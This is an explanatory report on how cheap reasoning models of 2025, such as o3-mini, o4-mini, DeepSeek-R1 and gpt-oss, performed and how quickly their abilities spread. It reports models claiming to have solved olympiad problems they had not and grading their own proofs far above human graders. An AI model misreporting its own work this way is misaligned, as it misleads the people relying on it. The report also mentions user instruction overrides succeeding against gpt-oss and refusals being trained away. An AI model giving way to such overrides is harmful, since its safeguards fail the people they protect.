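All six models in the first round of grading, including o3-mini, scored below 5%, which led to the widely repeated claim that no model could exceed that level. The claim no longer held after Petrov and colleagues added o3, o4-mini and others. o4-mini earned nearly full marks on the first problem and some on the fourth, the two easiest, and none on the other four. It matched o3 within the margin of error at less than a tenth of the cost. But its score is slightly less reliable than o3-mini's, because OpenAI released o4-mini after the problems had become public and the graders were not fully blind to which model they were marking.

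o3-mini's proofs were clearly laid out, but they often dismissed an essential step as "trivial". The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. o3-mini was no better at judging other proofs. When Petrov and colleagues gave it the marking scheme and a correct solution, it awarded its own attempts an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders. o4-mini was a stricter marker, but it still gave its own work almost twice the points that the humans did.

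Another common fault was assuming that a pattern in small cases continued. Training can fail to penalize this because only the final answer counts. In the earlier question about 7 to the power 2,025, a model can calculate the endings 07, 49, 43, 01 and 07, guess that they repeat, and reach the right answer. A proof must also explain why they repeat. The fourth power of 7 is 2,401, and multiplying by a number that ends in 01 leaves the last two digits unchanged.

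The essay on FrontierMath describes a similar weakness. Its author, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, tried o3-mini at high effort on problems from a Hungarian school competition. One problem was to determine whether a grasshopper could visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every possible length exactly once. o3-mini repeatedly got even the yes-or-no answer wrong, although five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved the problem. The author suspects that problems with numerical answers tend to depend more on accurate calculation than on new ideas, however hard their writers try to avoid this. These were informal trials in the ordinary chat interface, but they are consistent with the Olympiad results.

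As of late 2026, newer models have largely solved AIME and many other tests from this period, and AI systems write computer-checked proofs far beyond school olympiad level. The scores of o3-mini and o4-mini are useful mainly as a record of what cheap models could do in 2025.

### Facts and false claims

The small models scored lower than larger ones on tests of general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, OpenAI reported 86.9% for o3-mini and 91.8% for o1. The gap was much wider on SimpleQA, where models must answer short factual questions without a list of options. On that test, o4-mini almost never declined to answer, getting 20% of the questions right and 79% wrong, while o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong.

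PersonQA, a set of questions about people, allows a comparison with o3-mini. The first two columns of figures are from OpenAI's system cards. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Correct | False | Neither | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 59% |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
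| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini was also small and made less than a third as many false claims. o4-mini knew more of the answers than o3-mini but was also much more willing to guess. o3 showed the same tendency compared with o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and wrote that it needed more research to understand why.

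## How quickly did comparable reasoning reach other models and more people?

OpenAI's best released model at the end of 2024 was o1. A small OpenAI model roughly matched its reasoning in eight weeks, and a downloadable Chinese model did so in under seven. Downloadable models took longer to match o4-mini, between three and nine months depending on how strict the comparison is.

| How the ability spread | From | To | Time |
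|---|---|---|---|
| Large model to small model | o1, 5 December 2024 | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's paying users to its free users | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 20 weeks |
| OpenAI to another developer | o1, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Hosted service to downloadable model | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version, 28 May 2025 | 17 weeks |

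These pairings rely largely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. o1 scored 142.8 and o3-mini 141.6, but each estimate has a margin of several points, so the scores are indistinguishable. o3 and o4-mini, released on the same day, scored 147.3 and 146.9.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 eleven days before o3-mini, as an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. OpenAI had previewed o3-mini in December, so it can't have built the model in response to R1's release.

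R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). R1 was ahead of o1 in mathematics but behind it in science, and o3-mini beat R1 in both. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.9, about two points below o3-mini. R1's May update scored 142.2.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. At that ratio, the sample answer that cost 61.5 cents with o1 would have cost about 2 cents with R1, less than half the 4.5 cents it cost with o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training o1, but it calls its o1 figure speculative and considers many claims about how cheap R1 was to be overstated.

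DeepSeek published its training method along with the model. The method relied mainly on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had developed. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the earlier example, five of sixteen chains found the last two digits of 7 to the power 2,025, so the average reward was about 0.31. A correct chain was 0.69 above the average and a wrong one 0.31 below it. After rescaling these differences, the algorithm makes the chains above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, the developer doesn't have to train a second model to predict how well the first should do.

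R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the full model is still far too large for a home computer. DeepSeek therefore also released smaller models distilled from R1. The table lists the versions based on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
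| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion version kept almost nine-tenths of R1's AIME score. Below that size the losses grew quickly.

### OpenAI's own downloadable models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, about sixteen weeks after o4-mini. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presented gpt-oss-120b as nearly equal to o4-mini on core reasoning tests and gpt-oss-20b as similar to o3-mini. The table uses the same pairs, with all models at high effort.

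| Test | o3-mini | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, no tools | 87.3% | 92.1% | 93% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2025, no tools | 86.5% | 91.7% | 93% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 77.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% | 80.1% |
| Codeforces rating, no tools | 2,073 | 2,230 | – | 2,463 |
| Codeforces rating, with a terminal | – | 2,516 | 2,719 | 2,622 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.3% | 60.7% | 68.1% | 62.4% |
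| MMLU in 14 languages | 80.7% | 75.7% | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | – | 6.7% | 23.4% | 16.8% |

The smaller model beat o3-mini in mathematics and programming but did worse on tasks that depend on knowledge. The larger one roughly matched o4-mini in mathematics and science but trailed it in software repair, languages other than English and factual recall. It did much better than o4-mini on HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health.

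OpenAI's announcement slightly overstated how well gpt-oss-120b compared with o4-mini. It listed Codeforces among the tests on which gpt-oss-120b matched or exceeded o4-mini, but o4-mini's rating was 97 points higher, enough to finish ahead about 64 times in 100. On Aider's polyglot programming exercises, gpt-oss-120b scored 44.4% in OpenAI's tests, while o4-mini scored 72% in outside tests. Epoch AI's index puts gpt-oss-120b at 140.8, close to o3-mini and six points below o4-mini, though with an unusually wide margin of error.

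The hardware requirements were modest. At the common 16 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b's 117 billion parameters would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI compressed most of them to 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Both models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks but uses four of them for any given token. gpt-oss-120b therefore computes with 5.1 billion of its parameters per token, which makes it much faster than its size suggests.

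Unlike o4-mini, the gpt-oss models could not read images. They were also worse at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test of this, o4-mini followed the developer's instructions in 92% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 78% and gpt-oss-20b in 64%.

### A small model from outside the large companies

In April 2025, a small team from Agentica and Together AI announced DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a programming model they described as "on-par with o3-mini". They built it using published methods and other developers' models. *DeepCoder 14B Preview* (Luo, Tan et al., 2025) reports that they started from DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model and trained it by reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems whose solutions software could check. The training took two and a half weeks on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

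That comes to about 13,000 processor-hours, compared with 2.1 million for gpt-oss-120b. The DeepCoder figure leaves out most of the model's training, which Alibaba and DeepSeek had already done.

DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. A chart label in The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* shows that the o3-mini it matched was running at low effort. *Open, Compact Code Generator* gives Codeforces-style ratings of 1,936 for DeepCoder, 1,918 for o3-mini at low effort and 1,948 for R1. DeepCoder had matched o3-mini's lowest effort setting in one subject, programming, about ten weeks after o3-mini's release.

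### Why catching up took so little time

Published training recipes helped. DeepCoder's starting model had a rating of 1,791, and reinforcement learning raised it by 145 points. But other developers didn't need a full recipe to begin. OpenAI had published only an outline of its method for o1, yet several laboratories produced reasoning models within months. Just knowing that an approach works helps competitors decide where to focus their effort.

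Distillation probably did more for the smallest models. *rStar-Coder*, another programming project, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on a dataset of problems and long worked solutions checked against test cases. This raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 23.3% to 62.5%, about three points above o3-mini at low effort. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used to train a language model from scratch.

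Better base models (the ordinary language models that developers then train to reason) also mattered, because a developer starting from a weaker one would have had further to improve. DeepSeek built R1 on its own DeepSeek-V3, which scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 129.4 for the GPT-4o of the same period. Reasoning training then added about seven points.

Finally, some of the apparent catching up may come from tuning models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially prone to this. There are hints of it in the scores. gpt-oss-120b performs like o4-mini on AIME but more like o3-mini on the broader index. Another Epoch AI table lists DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model at 48% on GPQA Diamond instead of 59.1%, though a different test set-up could also explain the gap, and the two figures agree for the 32-billion version.

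### The dispute over distillation

By 2026 distillation had become a diplomatic issue. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to an American official cited in the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

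Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industrial use. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and training an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning tokens, such a project could copy o1's conclusions but not its full chain of thought, a limit that did not apply to R1, whose reasoning was visible.

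The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of the progress it explains. Chinese laboratories and developers of open models often have about a tenth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage but not the full tenfold one, and that these developers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get broad reasoning ability. If so, distillation could well be the largest single factor, as officials in Washington believe, but engineering and data would still explain a good deal of the progress.

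### How far downloadable models trail

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how long ago the best closed models reached it. The table gives its recent estimates and one from the UK's AI Security Institute that appeared in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Published | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
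| August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming graphics card | 6–12 months |
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 (UK institute) | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
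| October 2026 | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The latest estimate of the overall lag is four months, but the lag is longer for some skills. The gaming-card estimate assumed a card costing under $2,500. Epoch AI cautions that the real lag for models small enough to run on such a card may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest.

The time other models took to catch up varied widely. An open-weight model reached o3-mini's level in about four months. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came within about a point of o4-mini on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, three months after o4-mini's release, but the model that scored higher was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in January 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months.

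Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, as Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's estimate was specifically about cybersecurity, so the release didn't refute it. Epoch AI's October figure, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is at the lower end of his range.

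### Abilities relevant to risk

The small models also gained abilities that could do harm. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, estimated how long a task each model could complete with 50% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimates were about 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini and 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, according to OpenAI's published summary. METR tested slightly earlier versions of both models.

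OpenAI ran its own tests on hacking contests, in which competitors break into deliberately vulnerable systems. With 12 attempts per challenge, the models solved these shares:

| Level of challenge | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 80% | 89% |
| College | 55% | 68% |
| Professional | 41% | 59% |

One success in 12 attempts was enough to count, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. Pattern Labs, a security company, found a smaller gap between the two models. Each solved 23 of the company's 36 challenges and none of the four hardest. Neither model could complete OpenAI's simulated network intrusions without being given part of the solution.

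OpenAI rated the risks of the two small models on different scales. On the older scale, which ran from Low through Medium and High to Critical, o3-mini received Medium for autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity. Under the revised framework, o4-mini fell below High in every category.

"Below High" covers both Low and Medium on the old scale, so an increase from Low to Medium would not show in o4-mini's rating. Persuasion and autonomy were no longer separate categories. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model that was still High after safeguards, while under the new ones a High rating triggers a report on the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have meant a High rating.

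Such thresholds matter more for downloadable models, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have copies. OpenAI could shut down o4-mini in October 2026, but it can't recall gpt-oss, and users can train away a model's refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version to comply with dangerous requests and to do well in biology and hacking, and that version still fell short of the High threshold. Open-weight models have since become much more capable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.
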